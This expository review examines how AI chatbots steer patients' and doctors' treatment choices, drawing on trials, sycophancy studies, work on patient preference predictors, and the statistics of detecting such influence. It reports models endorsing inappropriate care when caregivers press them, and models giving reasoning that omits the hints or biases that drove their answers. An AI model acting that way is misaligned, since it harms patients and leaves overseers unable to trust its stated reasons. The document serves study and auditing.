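Patients with access received a link to the chatbot as soon as they booked, usually about a day before the visit. A start-up had built the chatbot by adapting a widely used type of general-purpose language model for health questions. It prompted patients to describe their symptoms and included a reminder that it did not replace a doctor.

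Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Patients mentioned medication in 11.4% of their messages and tests in 8.5%, but the chatbot brought up each in more than 58% of its replies. It therefore had many chances to influence which kinds of care were discussed. The table compares what the chatbot wrote about three kinds of care with how often patients then received them.

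| Kind of care | Mentions that included a caution | Mentions that recommended it without caution | Effect of access on the share of visits that included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 90.8% | 3.8% | down 2.2 points |
| Antibiotics | 87.6% | 7.8% | down 1.5 points |
| Diagnostic tests | 3.3% | 94.5% | up 2.7 points |

The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a base rate of 87%. The base rate for testing was 23%. Spending on medicines fell by about 7 yuan (roughly one US dollar) per visit. Spending on tests rose by about 6 yuan per visit, but that rise could have been due to chance. Total spending did not change measurably.

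In each row, care moved in the direction of the advice, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the caution that developers build into their models. But the control group had no chatbot, so the trial is good evidence that the chatbot changed care and weaker evidence that its lean was the reason. Overprescribing is well documented in China, and an impartial adviser might also have reduced prescriptions by telling patients that antibiotics don't work on colds. The rise in testing is harder to explain this way. To isolate the effect of the lean, a trial would need a second chatbot with a different lean.

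### From access to use

Most patients ignored the link. The chatbot was in use before only 998 of the 5,828 visits with access, or 17.1%, so the 4.6-point fall is an average over a few users and many non-users. To estimate the effect on users, Chen and colleagues in essence divided the effect of access by the share of patients who used it:

effect on users = 4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

For every 1,000 visits with access to the chatbot, about 171 patients used it, and 46 fewer visits ended with a prescription than without access. If the chatbot affected only the visits of patients who used it, it reduced the share of those visits ending with a prescription by about 27 percentage points (46/171) and increased the share with testing by about 16 points.

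The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on the 829 patients who never opened the chatbot. This is plausible but uncertain, because the hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to use it, and a few may have used another AI model instead. The result also applies only to the kind of patient who accepts such an offer. Users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and the patients who ignored the link might have reacted differently if persuaded to try it.

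A 27-point fall is very large for such short conversations. The researchers analysed 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, so a typical patient sent one message and read one reply. Dividing by 0.171 also makes the margin of error nearly six times larger. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The direction held when the researchers counted only each patient's first visit during the trial, except that the fall in antibiotics became too small to distinguish from chance.

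### Which doctors gave way

The chatbot had no contact with the physicians, so it could influence them only through what patients said or asked for. Chen and colleagues surveyed the physicians afterwards, and 171 of the 179 replied. Prescriptions fell and tests rose mostly among physicians who said they welcomed medical knowledge that patients had found elsewhere. Both changed little among those who thought patients should strictly follow the doctor's recommendations. Prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine also fell mostly among physicians who had prescribed a lot of it before the trial.

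A physician who takes a patient's requests seriously will also act on any influence a chatbot has had on those requests, which is a problem for anyone who wants doctors to listen to their patients. Another possible explanation is that physicians ordered extra tests to protect themselves against patients who seemed more likely to complain. Chen and colleagues consider this less likely, because defensive testing should not be concentrated among the doctors who are most open to patients' views.

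Physicians treated patients without chatbot access much the same whether or not they also saw patients who had it, and the differences between the two groups of physicians disappeared as soon as the trial ended. However, chatbot users made up only about 9% of the online visits to the 117 physicians. Doctors might well change their habits if most of their patients arrived with AI advice, but this trial could not have detected that.

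Some of the effect may have lasted. From October to December 2025, months after the links had expired, visits by patients who had once had access were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though this difference is only marginally significant. The two groups were equally likely to receive medication. If the difference in testing is real, either one short exchange changed what these patients asked for, or it introduced them to AI models that they kept using.

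Access also seems to have made patients slightly less satisfied with their doctors. In a survey after the visit, 83.3% of patients with access were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the others, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90%. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lowest among those with access. But in hospital records, patients in all groups bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests about equally often. Physicians tended to report that chatbot users described their symptoms more clearly but complied less, though these differences were imprecisely estimated.

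It is hard to say whether patients were better off. Prescribing fewer antibiotics is probably an improvement where doctors overuse them, but nobody reviewed whether the patients who went without them had needed them. Some of the additional tests may have found disease early, and others may have cost patients a day's wages without helping them. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, which could mean that they received better care or that they were less willing to make another trip to the hospital. The researchers also did not ask patients beforehand what they wanted from the visit, so the trial can't show whether their care moved closer to or further from what they wanted.

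### Do people act on what a chatbot tells them?

Surveys suggest that many people could be open to this kind of influence. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 19% had used it to understand or compare treatment options. Of those who asked about their physical health, 58% said they later saw a doctor or other professional. For the rest, the AI's answer may have been the last advice they got. *Invisible prescribers* (van Kolfschooten and Gross) points out that people who search Google for health information now also get an AI-written summary that they did not request and cannot permanently turn off.

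People also report acting on the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI model for 20 minutes and later said they had followed its advice on health, careers and relationships. Chen and colleagues cite the same work and say a large majority followed the advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants imagined being the patient and rated how likely they were to follow an answer. Low-accuracy AI answers averaged 3.85 and doctors' answers 3.68, a difference that could have been due to chance. However, *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

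Reported intentions are weak evidence of what happens in a real conversation, where people have to describe the problem themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

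When the models read the full scenarios themselves, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. Information got lost in two places:

- Participants left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model.
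- Participants did not recognise the right answer when they saw it. Of the conditions that the models suggested, 34.0% were correct. Of those that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were, so their own selection added very little.

The experiment tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Its scenarios also had right answers, unlike preference-sensitive decisions. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that a patient's decision will accurately reflect a model's advice.

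This seems at first to conflict with the Sichuan trial, where a single reply seems to have had a large effect. The effect may have been large because a tendency to favor or discourage certain care is much simpler to pass on than a diagnosis. A patient can forget most of what a chatbot wrote and still remember that it suggested a blood test and warned about antibiotics. If nearly every reply contains the same two messages, what each patient left out also matters less.

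### Two vaccine chatbots

Two trials of chatbots that promoted the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, help distinguish the chatbots' effect on what people want from their effect on what people do.

For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children, as far as they knew, had not received the HPV vaccine. On average, the parents put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. Some then spent at least three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and information about each parent's main reason for holding back. Others read government leaflets for at least three minutes, and a control group received nothing.

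Parents' intentions to vaccinate rose immediately by 0.48 standard deviations with the chatbot's usual style and by 0.33 with a more conversational one. The leaflets did at least as well, at 0.53. After 45 days, the effect of both chatbots had disappeared, but the leaflets still had a modest effect. Neither the chatbots nor the leaflets led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated. The trial may overstate the leaflets' advantage because it made parents spend three minutes on them. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, Sehgal doubts that every hesitant parent would do so at home.

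Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, got almost the reverse result in China. They randomly assigned 180 school classes (2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15) to a specially built vaccine chatbot or to the usual local promotion. Within two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents in the other group. Most of these were bookings; only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other had received a dose. Yet the chatbot made no detectable difference to how many parents said they were willing to vaccinate.

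The contrast may come from the parents' starting points. Nearly three-quarters of the Chinese parents were willing before the trial began, and probably lacked only information about prices, eligibility and where to go. Their chatbot helped them do what they already wanted, while the other tried to change the minds of reluctant parents and managed it only briefly. Longer conversations don't explain the contrast, because the median session with the Chinese chatbot lasted 2.9 minutes. But the trials differed in many other ways, including the country and what the control group received, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, advice should affect care most when patients don't strongly oppose it, which is often the case when a doctor offers two reasonable treatments.

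### Agreeing with whoever is asking

A chatbot's influence also depends on what the user expects. Many people who ask for medical advice expect to be given a treatment. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, found that participants repeatedly saw advice to rest as a failure to provide care. One of them called antibiotics "a guarantee". A model trained on users' approval may learn to recommend the treatments such users expect, an example of what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

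In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 450 cases in which someone asks on behalf of a child, an elderly parent or an animal. Each case had an action that clinical sources supported and an inferior one. A language model played the caregiver for up to five turns. It asked neutral questions in one version and kept requesting the inferior action in another, with the same medical facts in both. The table shows how often a model later endorsed inappropriate care, counting only cases in which its first answer to the neutral question was appropriate.

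| Model | Neutral questions | Requests for the inferior action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an acid-suppressing drug for a baby whose only symptom was spitting up, while still listing the clinical objections to the drug.

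The true effect may be much smaller than these figures suggest, because another language model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the answers. When two medical trainees rated a sample of the conversations, requests for the inferior action raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 points when the automatic judge rated the same conversations. The simulated caregivers were also unusually stubborn. Another reason for caution is that when Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the results only weakly matched those from the humans.

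Most models initially resisted requests for the inferior action. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases in its first reply, but the total reached 42.0% after one more message from the caregiver. This may help explain why stated preferences barely changed the recommendations in Basu's pilot, in which each model answered only once. A model may give a preference too little weight when a patient mentions it once and too much when the patient repeats it. How often patients repeat a preference is a poor guide to how much it matters to them, and relying on it favours confident patients over shy ones.

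The models also responded similarly to patients' and caregivers' preferences. In 112 cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues had either the patient or an adult child make the same request. Failures rose by 35.4 points when the patient asked and 33.4 when the child did. When caregivers pressed for the inferior option, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or suggested finding out, in fewer than one in five of the final replies assessed. A daughter who finds her father's exercises too much trouble could therefore get a model to agree that he should stop, without anyone asking what he wants.

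An instruction to put the patient's care first reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the children's cases, where the simulated parents combined a request with an emotional or practical appeal, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell from 40.1% to 32.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%.

Sycophancy can reinforce steering, even though a model that agrees with everyone does not push them all towards one option. In Sichuan, most patients arrived with symptoms and no treatment in mind, so the chatbot's own tendencies could shape which treatments it suggested. If a patient adopts one of those suggestions and then asks a second, sycophantic model about it, that model will probably agree.

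### Preferences that form in conversation

People who face a serious choice for the first time often have only vague values, such as wanting to live long and not wanting to be a burden, and they work out what these mean for the decision by talking it over. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) call settling one's own values through the act of choosing "formative autonomy". Although they broadly favour using language models to help patients give informed consent, they question the assumption made so far that a patient's preference exists before the advice, and that a good adviser discovers it while a bad one overrides it.

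An adviser who takes part in that process can influence its outcome without recommending anything. Suppose a cancer patient gets this question from a model: "How many months of life would you give up to avoid nausea?" The question implies that time and comfort can be traded for each other, and that the trade should be measured in months. If the model's first question is about survival and its fifth is about nausea, the order suggests that survival matters more. Allen and colleagues worry that a model could nudge patients towards certain rankings of values in this way, or settle an ambiguity before the patient has had time to think about it.

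This makes steering harder to define. In the earlier example, a model steers a patient if it lowers d, her loss from the side effect, from 0.30 to 0.05. But if she had no particular d before the conversation, there was no earlier value for the model to change.

Steering is hard to distinguish from good support because, as Allen and colleagues point out, useful help should change patients' choices too. Decision aids did this when they reduced demand for surgery. Comparing the choices of patients who used a model with those of patients who did not is therefore not enough to identify steering. Allen and colleagues suggest looking at the quality of the decision instead, including whether the choice matches the patient's stated values, whether it stays the same when the patient reconsiders, and whether the patient can explain it.

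Checking choices against values works only if someone recorded the values before the model could affect them. If a model has persuaded a patient that the side effect is minor, the patient will choose option A, explain the choice fluently and score perfectly. Allen and colleagues' proposal would partly address this by having a physician discuss goals and values with the patient first. The patient would then talk to the model at home, and the model would write a report on the patient's questions and concerns for the physician to review before obtaining consent. If the first conversation was detailed enough, the physician could notice that the patient's priorities had changed and ask why.

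Allen and colleagues also reply to the objection that models influence patients. They argue that every consultation does, because somebody has to choose the order and wording of the options. Physicians have their own biases, which they often don't notice. Small gifts from drug companies can affect what they prescribe, and payment for each service can encourage them to do more. Patients also hold back questions that they think are too trivial for a doctor, but they might ask a model. Some may find it easier to refuse treatment when no doctor is waiting for an answer.

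This reply works against anyone who compares models with an ideal doctor, but it is less convincing as reassurance because it shows only that models may be no worse than an imperfect alternative. *Accountability for large language models in health care* responds that a confident tone and apparent completeness can strengthen framing effects. It also argues that clinicians have traditionally been accountable for choosing what information comes first, and that patients should be told when AI is shaping that choice. Patients can allow for a surgeon's preference for operating if they know about it, but they have no comparable knowledge of a model's habits.

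### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, relatives or other surrogates usually try to decide as the patient would have. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises. Surrogates often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful.

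In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would use large surveys linking treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, religion and education, and estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would probably choose. Critics objected that this would treat patients as members of a group and ignore their own reasons.

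Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Allen and Wilkinson, proposed a version to meet that objection, called the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). The P4 would be a language model further trained on material by or about the individual patient. In the worked example, it would try to estimate one patient's d when nobody can ask the patient for it.

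Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, replied that such a digital twin would still not respect the patient's autonomy. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, summarise Starke and Jox as arguing that respect requires a grasp of the personal reasoning behind a preference, which comes from knowing the person. Earp and colleagues answer that whether a model can "understand" reasons depends on what the word means, and that the alternatives have faults too. They also describe an early prototype, built with somewhat different methods by a team that included Starke and Jox, that predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, matching or exceeding typical estimates for human surrogates.

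That still leaves about 29 wrong predictions in 100, on decisions that may include whether to keep someone alive. No one can check the predictions in the cases that matter most, because the patient can't say what they want. Researchers instead ask healthy people about imagined situations and compare their replies with the predictions. But those replies also depend on how the questions are framed, and people may feel differently once they are ill. Another critic, Sharadin, points out that trivial features of a prompt, such as its politeness, can change a model's output. Earp and colleagues accept that this needs systematic testing.

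A P4 could also bring back the problem of defaults, especially for people who rarely write about themselves. If a patient left little relevant writing, the model would have to fill the gaps from its general training, and its prediction might reflect the model's default values more than the patient's character. The family could easily take the prediction as more personal than it was.

Other critics would use the technology differently. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the P4 and proposes another AI-based way to predict preferences. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* favours digital tools that help people make their own choices in advance. Two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that the P4 could draft a person's written instructions while that person can still correct them, an idea Earp and colleagues welcome.

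The person can correct or reject the draft, which is a real safeguard, but a filled-in form also suggests an answer. Someone who has never thought about ventilators may read that they would decline one, find this reasonable and sign. An empty form, or a conversation that set out both options before showing the prediction, would make the model less likely to shape the preference it was supposed to record.

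## Why is this influence hard to detect in everyday care?

When a person signs a form that a model filled in, the form records a clear preference but doesn't show how much of it came from the model. In most care that a model influences, the record likewise contains a reasonable decision, which the doctor and patient may both believe was entirely theirs. Researchers can detect the influence in trials because they decide who receives which advice and record what happens next, whereas a hospital that simply lets its staff use a model does neither.

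### Each answer passes review

As with the scans for back pain, a reviewer who reads one case at a time finds nothing wrong, even if the model recommends the same option every time. Doctors' own checks have the same limit. *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with American physicians who had just used ChatGPT on three mock cases. Its title comes from one physician's account of checking the answers. A doctor who checks this way can catch a wrong dose but will accept whichever of two good drugs the model recommends.

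Reviewers who only read the notes may also judge them too kindly. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two Nigerian clinics who revised their care plans after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes rated the revised plans more highly. But physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

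Sometimes a chatbot steers patients through its interface rather than its text. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes two hypothetical chatbots that give identical, appropriate advice to see a clinician, but only one offers one-click booking with an affiliated clinic. A reviewer who compared only their words would rate them the same.

Reading more cases helps, but a handful is not enough. In the advertising experiment, the share of answers choosing the promoted drug rose from 35% to 47.6%. In 20 answers, a reviewer would expect to see the drug about seven times without the advertisement and nine or ten times with it. But even without the advertisement, about one in eight sets of 20 answers would include the drug ten or more times by chance.

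### How many cases it takes

Researchers usually plan a comparison to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference in either direction. If the share of patients who get the drug is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

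The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 35% to 47.6%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2494) / 0.126² ≈ 236

Detecting a rise from 35% to 36% in how often doctors choose a drug would take about 36,000 decisions in each group being compared, assuming 80% power and a 5% significance level. The number is so large because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference. A one-point shift is too small for any doctor to notice, yet across a million decisions it would put 10,000 patients on a different drug.

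The calculation assumes that everyone in one group used the model and nobody in the other did. Researchers often know only who was offered it. If a share c of those people use it, and the offer doesn't affect the rest, the difference between the groups shrinks to c times the effect on users. The required number of cases then grows by a factor of 1/c². At 17% take-up, as in the Sichuan hospital trial, a study would need about 35 times as many cases (1/0.17²).

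| Change among users | Cases per group if everyone offered the tool uses it | Cases per group if 17% use it |
|---|---|---|
| 35% to 47.6% | 236 | about 8,000 |
| 35% to 40% | about 1,470 | about 50,000 |
| 35% to 36% | about 36,000 | about 1.2 million |

By the same formula, the Sichuan trial, with about 5,800 visits in each group, could reliably detect only a change in testing of at least 2.2 percentage points across all the patients offered the chatbot. That corresponds to about 13 points among those who used it. If the chatbot had raised testing among its users by five points, the trial would probably not have detected the increase.

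*The distillation method*, a paper on trials with low take-up, warns that diluted results can lead developers to discard a programme that works for the people who use it. The same mistake would lead a hospital to clear an AI tool that steers patients or physicians. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* advises planning for a larger sample from the start, because recovering lost statistical power later usually means assuming, without proof, that people who use a treatment are comparable with people who don't.

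Patients of the same doctor also tend to get similar care, so each extra patient adds less information than the formula assumes. If each doctor contributed 50 patients and 5% of the variation in prescribing came from differences between doctors, comparing doctors who use the model with doctors who don't would require 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, times as many cases, which is about 810 instead of 236.

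### Nobody sees the decision without the model

Suppose a doctor consults a model and orders a scan. The model steered the decision only if the doctor would have chosen differently without it, and nobody observes that alternative. Asking the doctor may not help, since the intensive care doctors described earlier were poor judges of what had changed their prescriptions.

In everyday care, few doctors write down a plan before they consult a model, so there is usually no record of what they would have done without it. Abaluck and colleagues created that record by having health workers write a plan before they saw the model's feedback. The workers then changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Laboratory results showed that the revisions removed malaria tests that would have come back negative but added negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. The researchers could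 therefore see how decisions changed for each patient, although some of the changes may have come from taking a second look.

Comparing visits with and without AI is a poor way to measure its influence, because doctors choose when to use it. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* evaluated software that drafts notes from recorded conversations. The hospital knew which visits involved the software, but physicians had decided visit by visit whether to turn it on. With a model that gives advice, such choices could easily make it look as if the model changed decisions when it didn't. Suppose doctors consult the model about every puzzling patient and no others, and that 60% of the puzzling patients and 30% of the rest would have a scan anyway. Scan rates would be 30 percentage points higher in visits with the model, even if it had changed nothing.

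*AI adoption by human experts* asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge written cases of possible urinary infection before and after seeing a test result, which came from either an AI tool or an equally accurate dipstick. Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Linked administrative data showed that the physicians who ignored the AI used less technology in their clinics but prescribed much like the others. That similarity offers some reassurance about comparing doctors who use AI with those who don't. However, the data covered the physicians' general prescribing habits, so they could not show whether AI had changed any prescription.

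### The conversation is outside the record

A medical record shows the drug, the dose and perhaps the reason for the prescription, but seldom what the doctor typed into a separate AI website or the response. Patients' own conversations with AI are even harder to track, because a doctor learns about them only if the patient brings them up. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey*, more than 40 million Americans use ChatGPT for health questions every day, and seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations happen outside clinic hours.

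AI companies hold the logs of people's conversations with their models. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), for example, draws on anonymised messages to report that people send nearly 2 million a week about health insurance. Such data can show what people ask and what the model answers, but not which treatment they later received. Hospitals have a record of the treatment but not of the conversation.

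Even a study with access to a company's logs may not examine how its AI tool affects treatment. The JAMA study of OpenEvidence looked at who used the tool and what they asked, but not at how it affected patients, according to Harvard Medical School.

Outsiders often have to test clinical AI tools by hand. In a comparison of OpenEvidence and another clinical tool with general-purpose models, the evaluators had no automated way to submit questions to the clinical tools. "We had to manually sit there and enter every single query," one of them, Oermann, says in a press story reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Manual entry is tedious for a few hundred questions and infeasible for the 36,000 cases per group needed to detect a one-point shift.

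### The model changes without notice

A hospital could compare prescribing before and after a model changed, but only if it knew when the change happened. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, a study of chatbots' shopping advice, found that ChatGPT doesn't show logged-out users which model wrote an answer. It also found that when ChatGPT was asked the same question twice within hours, the websites cited in the two answers overlapped by only 26% on average.

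Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software developers that lets them choose the model and its settings. In the same audit, ChatGPT's website and its API received identical questions less than a second apart, and the sites they cited overlapped by 12%. Sources may vary less for medical answers than for advice about phones, but finding no influence in an API test is still weak evidence about what patients saw on the website.

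The effects of software updates are also hard to trace in regulated medical devices. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices on the American market, which found that 44.9% had received software updates. The available records only partly connected those updates with later safety problems. Studies of health chatbots rarely record the version, retrieval settings or interface, according to a systematic review cited in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*.

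Short-lived changes are especially easy to miss. If an update raised a drug's share from 35% to 47.6% for one month, and a hospital compared that half-year with the previous one, the drug's average share would rise by only 2.1 percentage points. Detecting that rise would take about 8,200 cases in each period, compared with 236 for the full 12.6-point rise. If the company had since withdrawn that version of the model, nobody could rerun the patients' questions on it.

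### The stated reasons may leave out the cause

Reading a model's explanation would take much less work than collecting thousands of cases to find a lean. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before or alongside the answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers test for this by changing the question and checking how the reasoning and the answer change.

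In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one test, they added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of cases but followed it about as often as the others did. If a model's explanation omits a hint written in the question, it seems even less likely to mention a preference the model picked up in training, which is far subtler and doesn't appear in the question.

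In another test, each step of the reasoning had to quote a passage from the question. The researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the reasoning was written to fit the answer. This is weaker evidence than the hint test, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and losing one may not matter. They also report that blanking out passages corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made correct answers wrong. But ChatGPT had answered only eight of the 100 questions wrongly, so its correction rate is based on very few questions, and overall accuracy fell slightly in all three models.

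Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited clinical details in medical questions. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, a small Llama model still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug. Across the 11 models with readable reasoning, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they checked. Sound reasoning might also skip a detail that makes no difference, so the 72.9% probably overstates the problem. The models were small by current standards, and the rate ranged from 26% to 96% across them.

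The closest research on steering comes from outside medicine. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, looking for factors that changed the outcome without appearing among the stated reasons. Most of the hiring biases it found shifted decisions by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion, a result that took 2,500 applications to establish. When the added sentence reversed the decision, only 12.4% of responses cited religion.

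In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in the first case and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the second. A medical model could likewise describe the same side effect as serious for one patient and manageable for another, and either explanation would look sound to someone who hadn't read the other.

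Scoring a model's answers more carefully does not show what influenced them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause it. A checklist verifies only what the text contains, so finding the cause requires changing something in the prompt and asking the model again.

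### Incident reports count harm

Hospitals and regulators also learn about problems from incident reports filed by staff and manufacturers. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an analysis of 266 American reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. The reports don't show how often people used the devices, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. They also rarely separate the AI's contribution from those of the hardware, the data or the user.

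Steering seldom produces anything to report. A patient who is steered towards an acceptable operation and recovers well has had no incident. If the operation causes a complication, it will probably be one of the known risks on the consent form, and the report will describe the complication, not the choice that led to it.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that reports on AI record the product's version, its input and output, what the user did next and, where possible, how many times people used it. These details would make errors much easier to trace, but someone would still have to notice an adverse event first.

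Monitoring a model's performance over time can also miss this influence. Researchers found that a risk model used across the Veterans Health Administration, the American health service for former soldiers, produced more false alarms over the years. They could tell because later events showed which predictions had been wrong. But when a patient has taken one of two good drugs, later events rarely show whether the other would have suited them better.

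### No group without the tool

To detect a model's influence, researchers need to compare the patients it affected with patients whose care it did not influence, and the second group is becoming scarce. Ophthalmology Times reports that 72% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey used AI in 2026, up from 48% in 2025. OpenEvidence counts almost two-thirds of American physicians as active users of its product, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Many of their patients will also have asked a chatbot.

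Suppose a tool raises a drug's share from 35% to 47.6% wherever doctors use it, and two regions are otherwise identical. If 60% of doctors use it in one region and 80% in the other, the drug's share will be 42.6% and 45.1%, respectively. Detecting that difference takes about 6,100 cases per region. If use rises to 95% and 100%, detecting the difference takes about 99,000 cases per region. Once every doctor in both regions uses the tool, the difference disappears, even though the tool's influence is at its greatest.

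Hospitals that compare their prescribing with the national average would then see nothing unusual, because the average would have moved with them. Researchers could compare current prescribing with the years before the tool arrived, but new trials, prices and guidelines will also have changed prescribing since then. The few doctors who never adopted AI might serve as a comparison group if, like the Danish sceptics, they prescribed much as their colleagues did before the tool arrived.

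### What the logs could show

Most of these obstacles also apply to older influences on doctors, and some apply more strongly. A drug company representative's visit usually leaves no transcript, and neither does a habit a surgeon picked up in training. To learn how much doctors' beliefs affected American medical spending, economists had to ask doctors about hypothetical patients. By contrast, a conversation with a model is stored word for word, with a timestamp, on a company's computers.

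The Sichuan trial shows what researchers can do with such logs. The chatbot saved every message, and Chen and colleagues used patient identifiers to link the logs to prescriptions and test orders. Of the 998 visits in which patients had used the chatbot, only 42 (about 4%) had conversations that could not be matched. The researchers could also send the patients' opening messages to six other models and compare the replies. They could not make the same comparison for a sales visit, because it cannot be repeated with a different representative.

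But the logs alone would not have been enough to show that the chatbot changed anyone's care. That also required comparable patients without access, whom the study had because it offered access at random. If a company gave researchers its logs but every user had received the same model, they could describe its advice in detail but not know what would have happened otherwise.

Linking physicians' use of AI to billing data is technically feasible. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared revenue, patient visits and denied insurance claims between physicians in one health system who had adopted AI note-taking software and those who had not. Such data can show whether the software's users see more patients or bring in more money, but not which of two acceptable treatments a patient received, or why.

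Getting access to the data is harder. In August 2026, the European Union put ChatGPT under the stricter rules that its Digital Services Act sets for the largest search engines. The rules include independent audits and data access for researchers, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. Conversations about illness are among the most private data a company can hold, so researchers would need strong safeguards to use them. To study treatment, they would also need the matching medical records, which hospitals and insurers hold.

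## How can this influence be audited?

Researchers rarely get both the conversations with a model and the matching medical records. But anyone with access to a model can learn a lot about its advice without either, by giving it the same case hundreds of times. Showing that the advice changes care is harder, because it requires a study of real clinicians or patients.

### Changing one element of a case

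In a paired test, the auditor might change the patient's group, the sponsor, the edition of a guideline or the patient's stated wish. A small test of a drug advertisement could go like this:

1. Write 100 cases in which at least two drugs are acceptable, and have independent clinicians confirm that they are.
2. Make two versions of each case, identical except that one begins with the advertisement. Make a third that begins with a neutral paragraph of the same length about the same drug.
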